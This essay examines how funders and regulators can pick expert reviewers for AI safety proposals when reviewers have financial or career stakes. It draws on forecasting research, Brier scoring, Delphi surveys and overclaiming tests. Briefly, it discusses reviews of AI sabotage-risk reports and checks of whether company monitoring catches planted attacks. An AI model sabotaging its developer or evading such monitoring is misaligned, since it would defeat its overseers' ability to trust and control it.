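# Choosing expert reviewers for AI safety proposals when the experts have reasons to overstate

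## What a reviewer is asked, and three ways to overstate

An AI safety proposal is a request for money or approval that rests on a claim about the safety of AI. Some proposals are research plans that need funding. Others are safety plans, safety cases or risk reports that a developer submits to get a system approved. The people who decide on them (officers of a fund, the board of a company, a regulator) can seldom check the claim themselves, so they turn to experts. A *respondent* is anyone whose judgement they ask for, and a *reviewer* is a respondent they choose to judge a particular proposal. But many people who know enough to review also have a *stake*, meaning that they gain or lose something from the verdict, such as money, a career, a reputation or the standing of a theory they have long defended.

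### Will it work, and is it safe enough?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a large fund for research into making AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 for in-depth assessment by expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. According to AISI's *How to apply*, assessors ask whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. Only the questions about feasibility and the strength of the team directly concern whether the method will work.

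The same rules already guard, in part, against reviewers with a stake in the outcome. Each shortlisted applicant spends four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, and the final panel must be independent of those sponsors, who might well want the applicants they helped to win. But each funder may also score by its own criteria, and the backers include Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems the research concerns.

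Other funders divide the work differently. At ARIA, a British public agency for ambitious research, reviewers without conflicts of interest give independent opinions, and a programme director then recommends what to fund. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months on one call for technical safety research. AI companies also give grants. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* promised applicants a review within a week of the deadline, which leaves little time for outside opinions.

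A developer that wants approval for a system has to defend a different sort of claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A risk report serves a similar purpose. In one from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was "very low but not negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Some of these documents now have legal backing. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to cover the models that California's and the European Union's AI laws regulate.

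A claim that a system is safe needs a much higher probability of being true than a claim that a research plan will work. A fund that backs 60 projects can do very well if a dozen of them succeed, so a plan with a 20% chance of working may deserve its grant. But a 20% chance that a system causes a catastrophe would be an excellent reason to keep it switched off, and the debate about such a system is over whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. Safety claims are also harder to check afterward. If a research plan has a clear target, people can see whether it was met, but a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 5%.

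### Why the deciders need experts

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that nobody can do this for catastrophic AI risk, because the catastrophes have not happened and the assessments are meant to prevent them. Laws and codes call for risk assessments from developers but leave the method largely open. A benchmark can show that a model has some ability, but it gives little idea of how often people will misuse that ability or how much harm they will do. Jackson and colleagues think expert judgement is increasingly used partly to make up for what the tests cannot measure.

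Much of the evidence is also private. When METR reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the unredacted text, and METR (2026) tried to mark where its conclusions rested on evidence the public could not see. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work as embedded evaluators, assessors with access to a company's internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive: saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access was narrower in practice. One of the four, Apollo Research, must bring OpenAI in before it has a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not already approved. An expert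 outside these arrangements has to judge from what the developer publishes.

At a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues, 22 experts noted that few people specialize in a risk such as cyberattack, and that fewer still also understand AI development. Good generalist forecasters might partly stand in for these specialists, but it is an open question whether they can estimate how much an AI model helps with one particular step of a cyberattack. In a field this small, the person who understands a proposal best has quite likely worked with its author or competed with them for the same grant.

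### A board and five candidates

In an invented example, a funding board receives a proposal for a test that detects deceptive behaviour in AI models. The board wants to know the probability that the test will pass a third-party trial within two years. To pass, the test must catch at least 90 of 100 models deliberately trained to deceive and wrongly flag no more than 5 of 100 ordinary ones. Five people are available to review the proposal.

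| Candidate | What the candidate knows | Stake | Likely push on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer's former co-author | The method, from the inside | Friendship, and the reputation of joint work | Up |
| A developer's employee with equity | How real models behave, including unreleased ones | The value of the shares | Up or down |
| A researcher with a rival method | The technical problem and its traps | Grants and standing for the other approach | Down |
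| A generalist forecaster | How often ambitious projects succeed | A forecasting record | Little in either direction |
| An academic with thin knowledge of the field | Research methods in general | Being seen as an expert on AI | Unclear |

The employee's answer is the hardest to correct, because the board can know that she owns equity and still not know which way it biases her. A working test might be good for the shares, by reassuring customers and regulators about the company's models, but it might also hurt them by catching those models deceiving people.

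### Overstating expertise, outcome and certainty

An *overstatement* is a report more extreme than the evidence warrants, whatever the cause. To separate the causes, let *e* be the probability that the evidence warrants, *b* the respondent's actual estimate, and *r* the estimate he or she reports. Suppose that the evidence on the deception test warrants 0.4, while the former co-author believes the probability is 0.55 and reports 0.8. The report is 0.4 too high. Mistaken belief accounts for 0.15 of that (*b* − *e*), and the other 0.25 (*r* − *b*) is *strategic misreport*, a report that knowingly differs from what the respondent believes.

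The mistaken part can be random error or honest optimism. Random error is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it tends to cancel out when a board averages many reports. Honest optimism is consistently too high, so averaging more optimists' reports doesn't remove it. The board sees only the 0.8, but the fault behind it matters because a reviewer who is sincerely too hopeful may improve with feedback, while one who is deliberately overstating needs a reason to stop. A misreport can also be too low, as when a co-author who believes 0.7 says 0.5 to look impartial.

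Respondents can overstate their own *expertise*. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy separate two forms of this that people often confuse. A student overestimates her performance if she thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three, and she overplaces herself if she thinks she came top when half the class beat her. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but believe that others did better. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the vegetation of the Amazon.

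People can overrate themselves without being vain. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so their guesses move towards what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected to get five out of ten and actually got two will tend to guess somewhere in between. The academic on the board's list could therefore sincerely overrate his grasp of a difficult field while conceding that others know more. A board that asked only how he ranks among his peers might take the modest answer as a sign of good judgement. If he rates his knowledge at six out of ten on Monday and four on Friday, that is random error. If he knows that he is out of his depth and accepts because the appointment will look good, he has misreported. Much of this research used quizzes and similar tasks, so applying it to scholars judging their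 fitness to review is an extrapolation, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

Second, a reviewer can overstate the *outcome*, whether that means success, safety or danger. For example, the researcher with the rival method gives the deception test a probability of 0.1 when the evidence warrants 0.4. He may have misread a results table, an error that could as easily have led him to say 0.7. He may sincerely believe, after ten years on another approach, that this one is hopeless, which is the pessimistic counterpart of honest optimism. Or he may privately think the probability is 0.35 but want the money to go elsewhere.

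Overstated *certainty*, which Moore and Healy call overprecision, is harder to see because the verdict itself can be right. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Asking in a different way changes how much too narrow the ranges are, but it does not make them too wide, so random error is a poor explanation. Suppose the developer's employee says that the test will catch between 88 and 92 of the 100 deceptive models, and it catches 70. Every demonstration she attended may have gone well, or she may have had doubts and left them out because reviewers who hesitate look less expert.

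On a yes-or-no question, this fault is indistinguishable from the previous one, as Moore and Healy show with a quiz item on whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of the answer also overrates their chance of being right. Likewise, a reviewer who gives the deception test a probability of 0.95 has overstated both the outcome and the certainty. To tell the two faults apart, a board also has to ask for a range or for the evidence behind the figure.

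METR did the latter in a review of another Anthropic risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and one missing answer was counted as negative. METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. The overstatement METR found could have come from carelessness or hope as easily as from tactics.

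### Stakes that push towards "dangerous"

The obvious worry is that a developer that wants its system approved will overstate its safety. Incentives to overstate the danger get less attention. A safety researcher may depend on grants that are easier to get when the danger looks large, and critics can have interests of their own. When OpenAI announced its four outside assessors, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company could withhold information from them and choose which staff they met. The magazine also disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

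That is a real stake, and it points towards an unfavourable verdict, but it doesn't make the objection wrong. NPR described similar limits on access to staff, and OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, thereby conceding that there is a list. A board that knows someone has a stake knows where to check, but it still has to check the claim itself.

### Calibration and the Brier score

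We can check probabilities if we later learn the outcomes. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters under the scoring systems of the day could end up predicting something other than what they expected, because it was often easier to analyse the score than the weather. His remedy, in its common modern form for a yes-or-no event, is

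Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. It is one of the proper scoring rules, under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected result.

Suppose the generalist forecaster gives the deception test a probability of 0.7. If the test meets the criterion, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it fails, she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A reviewer who said 0.95 would score 0.0025 or 0.9025, so the extra confidence improves the score by about 0.09 if the test meets the criterion and worsens it by about 0.41 if it fails.

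Overstatement worsens a reviewer's average score over a series of forecasts. Suppose a reviewer gives ten proposals a probability of 0.9 each, and six succeed. The average score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Had the reviewer said 0.6 each time, it would have been a better (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Even answering 0.5 every time, which requires no knowledge of the proposals, would have scored better than 0.9, at 0.25.

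Calibration is only part of skill, though. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three occasions. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored better, at 0.095. (Brier's own figures are 0.42 and 0.19, because his original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2.) Similarly, a reviewer who forecasts the average success rate for every proposal is well calibrated but doesn't help a board choose between them.

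The board with the deception test will also have only one outcome to score estimates against, two years from now. If the test succeeds, the co-author who said 0.8 will score 0.04 and the forecaster who said 0.7 will score 0.09, even if the evidence supported only 0.4.

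## How a stake changes what experts say

The former co-author gave the deception test a probability of 0.8 when the evidence warranted 0.4. A board that knows about the friendship may want to lower his figure to correct for bias. How much to lower it, and whether that would help at all, depends on how the stake affected his answer. It could have done so in at least four ways.

### Four routes from a stake to an answer

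*Self-selection* can raise experts' average estimate even when all of them are sincere and none has changed their mind. People who think a problem is solvable are more likely to make a career of it and to answer a survey about it. Suppose half of 1,000 graduate students give a line of research a 0.2 chance of working and the other half give it 0.6, for an average of 0.4. If the optimists are three times as likely to enter the field, the average inside the field is 0.5. If the optimists there are also twice as likely to answer a survey, the average answer is about 0.54. Surveying more people in the field wouldn't correct this, because most of the pessimists went elsewhere.

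An organiser can also bias a panel on purpose. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously in rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. In slides on how to manipulate a Delphi, the foresight consultant Karlheinz Steinmüller lists three ways to bias the survey from the start: inviting only experts whose opinions the organiser already knows, offering incentives that attract some kinds of expert more than others, and perhaps inviting dummy experts.

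In *motivated reasoning*, the stake changes what a person believes. The co-author wants the deception test to work, so he looks for flaws in trials that go badly but not in trials that go well. His sincere estimate ends up at 0.55.

Someone with a *partial view* sees only one part of the problem. The engineer who built a detector knows how well it does in her own laboratory, but she may know much less about whether a third party can assemble 100 suitable models and agree on a protocol within two years. Her estimate would be too high even if she had nothing to gain. But the job that limited her view also gave her the stake, so an outsider can't easily tell which one raised her estimate.

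*Strategic misreport* took the co-author the rest of the way, from 0.55 to 0.8.

| Route | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Self-selection | The gap shrinks when organisers sample the whole field and chase people who did not reply. Respondents held the same views before they had the stake. |
| Motivated reasoning | People who receive a stake at random shift their estimates, and stick to them in private even when accuracy pays. |
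| Partial view | Estimates move once the respondent learns about the missing part. People with the same job and no stake make the same error. |
| Strategic misreport | The same person gives a different figure in private, or when accuracy pays better than the verdict does. |

The cleanest of these tests assigns stakes at random, so that what people stand to gain is unrelated to what they know. Researchers have done something like this with forensic experts hired by one side and with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but studies of drug advisory committees have had to rely on the financial ties members already had. Researchers can't randomly assign people ten years of commitment to a research method, so for many of the stakes in AI safety we have only indirect evidence.

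### Optimism among the best informed

Some of that evidence comes from technology foresight, in which governments ask large numbers of experts which innovations will arrive and when. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Delphi Austria* describes a two-round survey of 1,127 experts from science, business, public administration and user groups. They assessed nearly 300 innovations that seemed important for the following 15 years, in seven fields including medical technology, transport and organic food.

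Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used the Austrian survey of 1998 and a German one of 1993 to examine whether the most expert respondents give the best answers. Respondents had rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it higher were more optimistic. Among those with the top ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or administration. They were most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how innovative it was, and who would lead in exploiting it commercially.

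Tichy attributes the optimism to the experts' involvement, which can bias their reasoning, and to their underestimating how hard it is to realise an innovation and get people to use it. Optimism rose with knowledge, but either cause could explain that, and so could self-selection, since people learn most about the things they believe in. The comparison between experts in business and academia is more informative, because they all claimed top knowledge and differed mainly in their employer. Even so, a top rating may not mean the same thing in both groups. A production engineer might be more hopeful about manufacturing a new material because she knows more about manufacturing than an academic does.

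The optimism was greatest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, such as new ways of arranging work, which fits the partial-view explanation rather well. Specialists know how a speculative technology can fail, but an organisational change mostly fails because other people don't go along with it, and a specialist may never have had to deal with those people. The Austrian respondents as a whole doubted that organisational innovations could be realised, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

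Tichy nevertheless defends self-rating as a way to select experts. Self-ratings can sort people by how much they know even if those who know most are biased in one direction, and an organiser who has the ratings can see that bias. He advises against filling a panel from the top group alone, and would mix experts of different grades, kinds of knowledge and employers. The board with the deception test would then keep the co-author, who understands the method from the inside, and consider his figure alongside those of the forecaster and the academic.

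That advice assumes the top group was wrong. But Tichy was writing four years after an Austrian survey that looked 15 years ahead, so most of the outcomes were still unknown. The specialists were more hopeful than their colleagues, possibly with good reason.

Few people go back to check expert forecasts. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, assessed experts' estimates in the British exercise. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Their admission is more credible because they were criticising their own work, although disillusioned people may also be too harsh.

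Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, re-examined a study of medical devices after five years and found that experts had backed some things that did not succeed and missed others that did. Apreda and colleagues attribute these errors to cognitive and motivational biases, which they trace to the experts' difficulty in thinking about a device's purpose separately from the device itself. Optimism about their own field would not explain why experts missed some successes. A board that guards only against overoptimistic insiders could therefore lose good proposals that the insiders did not take seriously.

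None of this rules out *gaming*, that is, answering so as to steer the result. Participants in a foresight exercise often have a reason to do it. In Austria the results directly influenced new support programmes for cleaner production and food clusters, and most of the proposals that won support under a new programme for research centres were in fields the Delphi had marked as promising. An expert who wanted money for his field therefore had a motive to call it promising. His answers alone can't show whether he acted on that motive, because a sincere enthusiast would have given the same answers.

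### Wanting and expecting

One can also ask people directly what they hope for instead of inferring it from where they work. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, Rowe and Wright (1996) had groups forecast economic and political events under three Delphi-like procedures, which differed in whether people got feedback and of what kind. They recorded how desirable each person found the forecasts, along with the person's confidence and claimed expertise, and related these measures to the person's accuracy and willingness to change an estimate. Accuracy improved under all three procedures, even the one without feedback. Some of the measures were more useful than others for choosing panel members in advance.

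*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) examined six Delphi studies and found that participants systematically gave higher probabilities to events they wanted and lower probabilities to events they did not want.

Wishful thinking is the natural explanation when people give higher probabilities to events they want, but there are others. People may come to want what they already think is likely. Desirable events may also really be more likely, because people work to bring them about and to prevent undesirable ones. Judging whether the probabilities are too high requires knowing how often the events happened.

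The board can, with almost no effort, ask each candidate how much he or she would like the deception test to succeed. The answer might reveal loyalties that a financial declaration misses, such as the rival researcher's attachment to his own method. It wouldn't expose a candidate who answers strategically, since he or she has as much reason to distort that answer as the forecast.

### Who answers questions about AI

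AI has its own history of selected optimists. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people working in or around the field on when AI would reach the level of an adult human. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, reports that nobody chose five years, one person chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. So 46 of the 63 respondents chose 50 years or longer, and the 17 who expected it within 20 years were wrong.

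*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* compares Michie's poll with predictions that experts had published on their own initiative. For the comparison, it assigns each published prediction to the nearest answer option in the poll, so anything from 15 to 35 years counts as 20. The published predictions were still clearly sooner. Self-selection is an obvious explanation, since someone who expects nothing for a century has little reason to write an article about it. But the post itself treats the poll as a single data point. The same analysis had found little difference in accuracy between experts and non-experts. A commenter added that surveys at conferences on general AI would not have helped, because the people who attend are extremely self-selected.

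Recent surveys are much larger, and the best of them found little difference between insiders and outsiders. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of LEAP, a monthly survey of forecasts about AI. The Institute compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold used. The Institute concluded that the groups largely expect similar futures, and that its data did not support the popular idea that company employees expect faster progress.

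That is evidence against a large effect of working in industry, but it is weaker evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 gave an event an average probability of 30% and the other 56 gave it 15%, the industry average would be 19%, and the difference between the two groups would be easy to miss.

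The forecasts of these companies' leaders do differ from those of other experts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Leaders have the most money at stake, but they also see unreleased models, and the press repeats their boldest remarks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared public statements with survey answers, much as the post on Michie's poll did, so self-selection could account for part of the gap. It is also unclear whether a financial stake would lead them to overstate or understate job losses, since a warning of mass unemployment might frighten regulators or might persuade investors that the product is powerful.

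Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) found that AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. Industry experts' loyalty to their employers could explain this, but so could better knowledge of what companies do. Experts who distrust AI companies may also avoid working for them.

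AI researchers are generally more hopeful about AI than the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024 and compares some of their answers with earlier surveys of the British public. 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did. Yet both groups picked the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. If researchers were only protecting their field's reputation, one would expect them to play down the harms too.

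Self-selection probably explains a good part of the difference over benefits, because few people who think AI is useless take up AI research. It may also have affected the survey. The organisers invited 99,516 paper authors and got 4,260 usable responses, about 4%. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are better evidence about people with careers in AI than about people with shares in it.

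O'Donovan and colleagues also cite an expectation from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step away. This is compatible with Tichy's finding, despite the apparent conflict, because an engineer can be hopeful about her project and still know of many more ways it could fail than an outsider does.

### The argument over employee equity

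The developer's employee on the board's list owns shares in the company. Anthropic staff and their critics have argued publicly about how much such a stake matters.

Critics think that someone who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. AI risk is hard to measure, so the evidence will rarely be clear enough to leave an assessor only one possible conclusion, and even honorable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. A shareholder may also recognise that a pause would be best for the world and still not want to lose money on it.

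One employee who holds equity said they rarely thought about the value of their shares when arguing inside the company for measures that would cost it money. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. That seems right, so introspection can't settle the matter for either side. The employee's better argument was that other pressures are far stronger: friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing, a secure job with high status, and the pleasure of being in the know. This may well be true, but it is a reason to worry about the influence of colleagues as well as shares, and people can give up their shares while also addressing that influence.

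Some employees have pledged much of their equity to charity, which makes their stake less selfish but not necessarily smaller. If an employee holds shares worth $4 million and an unfavourable safety finding would cut their value by 10%, she would lose $400,000. If she has pledged half the shares, and the company adds three more for each one she gives, her own loss falls to $200,000, but the charities lose $800,000. If she cares about those charities, she has more to lose than before the pledge. The employee who made the argument about colleagues concedes that pledged money is a source of bias, but adds that refusing equity would barely change it, because colleagues hold far more equity that will go to similar causes.

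A rule against equity could also change who does safety work. If safety staff were paid much less than the people who make models more capable, good researchers who care about money would move to capabilities work. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid that. They would still have a financial stake, because they could lose their salary by making trouble, but their salary wouldn't fall by 10% when a release is delayed, as the value of equity could.

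Equity can even make a warning more credible. An employee who tells her colleagues that a release should wait, even though the delay will cost her as much as it costs them, is arguing against her own financial interest. Everyone inside the company can see that, but outsiders often can't, and many of them take talk of extinction for marketing.

Nobody in this argument measured how much equity changes an expert's safety judgement, so the size of the effect is still a guess. Even so, an outside board has a fairly strong case for preferring an equally knowledgeable reviewer without shares, though often no such reviewer exists.

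### "She has a stake, so she is biased"

Suppose the employee gives the deception test 0.7 and four outsiders average 0.4. Her job gave her shares, but it also let her watch the test run on unreleased models. Either could have produced the 0.3 gap, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of her bias.

When experts and outsiders disagree, the outsiders may be wrong, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of the experts' bias. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Werner and Zeidler (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate about both average outcomes and treatment effects. Effort and structured reasoning improved the households' predictions, but they remained much less accurate than the economists'.

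The outcomes of AI forecasts are often still years away. In the LEAP survey, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2030. The experts as a group will have been closer to the truth if it does, but until the outcome is known, the gap between the two groups doesn't measure anyone's bias. Even if the experts turn out to be closer, that won't confirm everything company leaders have predicted, and some of their predictions are too vague to score.

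To find out whether the employee is biased, the board would need a record of her forecasts and their outcomes. Suppose she averages 0.7 over 50 proposals and the outsiders average 0.4. If 35 succeed, she was right and the outsiders were too pessimistic, whereas 20 successes would mean the outsiders were right. With 50 independent proposals, chance typically moves the success rate by about seven percentage points, so a 30-point gap would be clear. If she averaged 0.6 and the outsiders 0.5, the board would need about 100 outcomes before the gap was even twice the typical chance variation.

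A poor record would still not prove that the shares biased her forecasts, because an incomplete view also causes errors. The board could compare her forecasts on matters that affect the shares with her forecasts on equally difficult matters that don't. If her forecasts are too high by an average of 0.15 when she has money at stake and 0.05 when she doesn't, the stake plausibly accounts for the 0.10 difference. The board could instead compare her with people who know as much but own no shares. Tichy's comparison of business and academic experts came close to this, but he had no outcomes to check their assessments against.

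A funder that backs dozens of projects a year could collect such records within a few years, but a regulator deciding whether the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.01% will never have them. The regulator can only test the smaller claims behind the estimate, such as how often a company's monitoring catches a planted attack, and see whether people with a stake get them wrong in their own favour.

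## Credentials, self-ratings and peer recommendation as signs of expertise

The board with the deception test needs reviewers now, and the forecaster is the only candidate with a record of scored predictions. For the others, the board has CVs, their own accounts of what they know, and recommendations from other people. These are good evidence that someone belongs to a field, but much weaker evidence of whose estimate will be most accurate.

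### Degrees, years and publications

A degree shows that someone once learned a body of knowledge. It takes years to earn and is quick to verify, so few candidates will invent one, but a doctorate in computer science may have nothing to do with deceptive AI models. Years of experience are easier to inflate because the candidate decides what counts. Someone who taught statistics for 20 years and recently moved to AI can claim two decades in "machine learning and related methods". Publication counts measure output, and researchers can raise them by splitting results across papers or adding each other as co-authors. They also miss people in companies that keep their research private.

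Experience improves judgement in some jobs. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a review chapter on expert advice in conservation, gives the example of weather forecasters, who work on a fairly predictable problem and constantly find out whether they were right. People who estimate environmental risks seldom get that feedback, because the outcomes are distant and hard to check. Someone who has reviewed AI safety proposals for ten years may likewise never have learned how the rejected ones would have done.

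Some evidence suggests that credentials indicate expertise up to a threshold, beyond which further credentials add little. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* reports a quiz on research methods in which undergraduates got 59% right, while PhD students and postdoctoral researchers both got 74%. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a study in which 76 people forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature. Those who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had published none, by about 15 percentage points. Neither further publications nor years of experience made a difference.

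### Whether colleagues can tell who will be right

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether scientists know which of their colleagues will be accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, veterinary science and ecology. Each group had 13 to 25 members, from relative novices to people with decades of experience. Members briefly described their careers, in some workshops for only about a minute, then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on test questions. The researchers measured each person's status by the average rating from the others.

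The test had five to ten questions in the group's own field, whose answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each quantity, people gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. They then saw everyone's estimates, discussed the differences with a facilitator and answered again in private. Burgman and colleagues scored the best guesses after rescaling them so that no single extreme answer would dominate.

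Self-ratings correlated closely with status, at 0.85 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Status also rose with years of experience, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. Across the six groups, the correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive value means that higher-status people did better. None of these correlations with accuracy was statistically significant.

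Status may still be somewhat informative. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so one workshop could easily miss a modest relationship. The average correlation across the groups, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 in both rounds. If that is the true figure and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, choosing the higher-status of two people gets the more accurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

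By the same arithmetic, self-ratings and colleagues' ratings would rank two people in the same order about 82% of the time. But most people in the workshops had never met, so both ratings must have rested largely on the same short summary of a career. A board may therefore be wrong to count a candidate's high self-rating and his peers' agreement with it as two separate pieces of evidence.

Discussion was a more reliable way to get accurate answers than relying on status. Average accuracy improved in all six groups after people saw and discussed each other's estimates. In a workshop on frog ecology, several of the most experienced members improved so much that the correlation between status and accuracy rose from −0.19 to 0.47. They may have known the subject all along but misunderstood the questions, since the discussion also settled what the words meant. The group's average answer after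 discussion was usually at least as good as its highest-status member's answer before discussion. This comparison somewhat favours the groups, because the individual had not yet benefited from the discussion.

### Asking people how much they know

Candidates can easily inflate their self-ratings. Tichy defended self-rating as a way to sort experts by knowledge, and the neuroscience quiz partly supports him. People who called themselves experts scored 81%, those who chose "sort of expert" scored 75%, and those who said they were not experts scored 66%.

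The ratings were much less useful for comparing people with different training. Self-declared non-experts whose first degree was in a methods subject got 86%, while self-declared experts from biology got 83% and those from psychology 79%. People presumably judged themselves against those they had studied with. The developer's employee, who works among specialists, might therefore rate herself lower than an academic who is the only person in his department to have read anything about deceptive models.

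A board can make false self-ratings easier to catch by defining the scale more precisely. In the reef study, a 10 meant specialist understanding, such as that of someone who regularly collects data on the topic or signs off reports about it. Even so, higher self-ratings went with only slightly better accuracy in each of the five subject areas, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.17, none of them significant. A board can use honest answers on that scale to identify who works on a subject, but forecasting next month's starfish numbers seems to be a different skill.

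### Catching claims to impossible knowledge

The *overclaiming technique* makes self-ratings partly checkable by asking about things that don't exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked students to rate their familiarity with 150 names, events and terms, 30 of them invented, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6. *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) reproduces the physical sciences page, which lists "nebula" and "photon" alongside the fictitious "cholarine" and "plates of parallax".

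The simplest scoring needs two rates. The *hit rate* (H) is the share of real items that a respondent claims to know, and the *false-alarm rate* (F) is the share of invented items that he or she claims to know. Then

accuracy = H − F

bias = H + F

Suppose the board gives the academic a list of 24 real terms from AI safety, such as "reward hacking" (a system getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and six invented ones, such as "gradient quarantine". He claims to know 18 of the real terms and three of the invented ones. His hit rate is 18/24 = 0.75 and his false-alarm rate is 3/6 = 0.50, so his accuracy (the difference) is 0.25 and his bias (the sum) is 1.25. The forecaster claims to know nine real terms and no invented ones, so her accuracy and bias are both 0.375. He looks twice as knowledgeable as she does if the board counts only the real terms each claims to know, but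 her accuracy is higher.

Six invented terms are too few to show which of the two is more accurate, though. If the academic had claimed to know two of them instead of three, his accuracy would have been 0.42, higher than hers. Paulhus and colleagues used 30 invented items and a more elaborate formula, which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve before subtracting. They also repeated the calculation at every point on the familiarity scale.

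In the 2004 study, accuracy scores correlated at 0.46 to 0.50 with an IQ test and a vocabulary test, which is good for a questionnaire where people only report what they know. Bias correlated with narcissism. In the 2003 study, it also correlated with bragging and egotism, as judged by other students who had spent seven weeks in discussion groups with the person.

Overclaiming can be deliberate or sincere. When Paulhus and colleagues warned students that some items did not exist, the students claimed to know less. When they asked students to make as good an impression as possible, the students claimed to know more, even though they knew some items were invented. Candidates for a prestigious reviewing job have much the same motive to impress.

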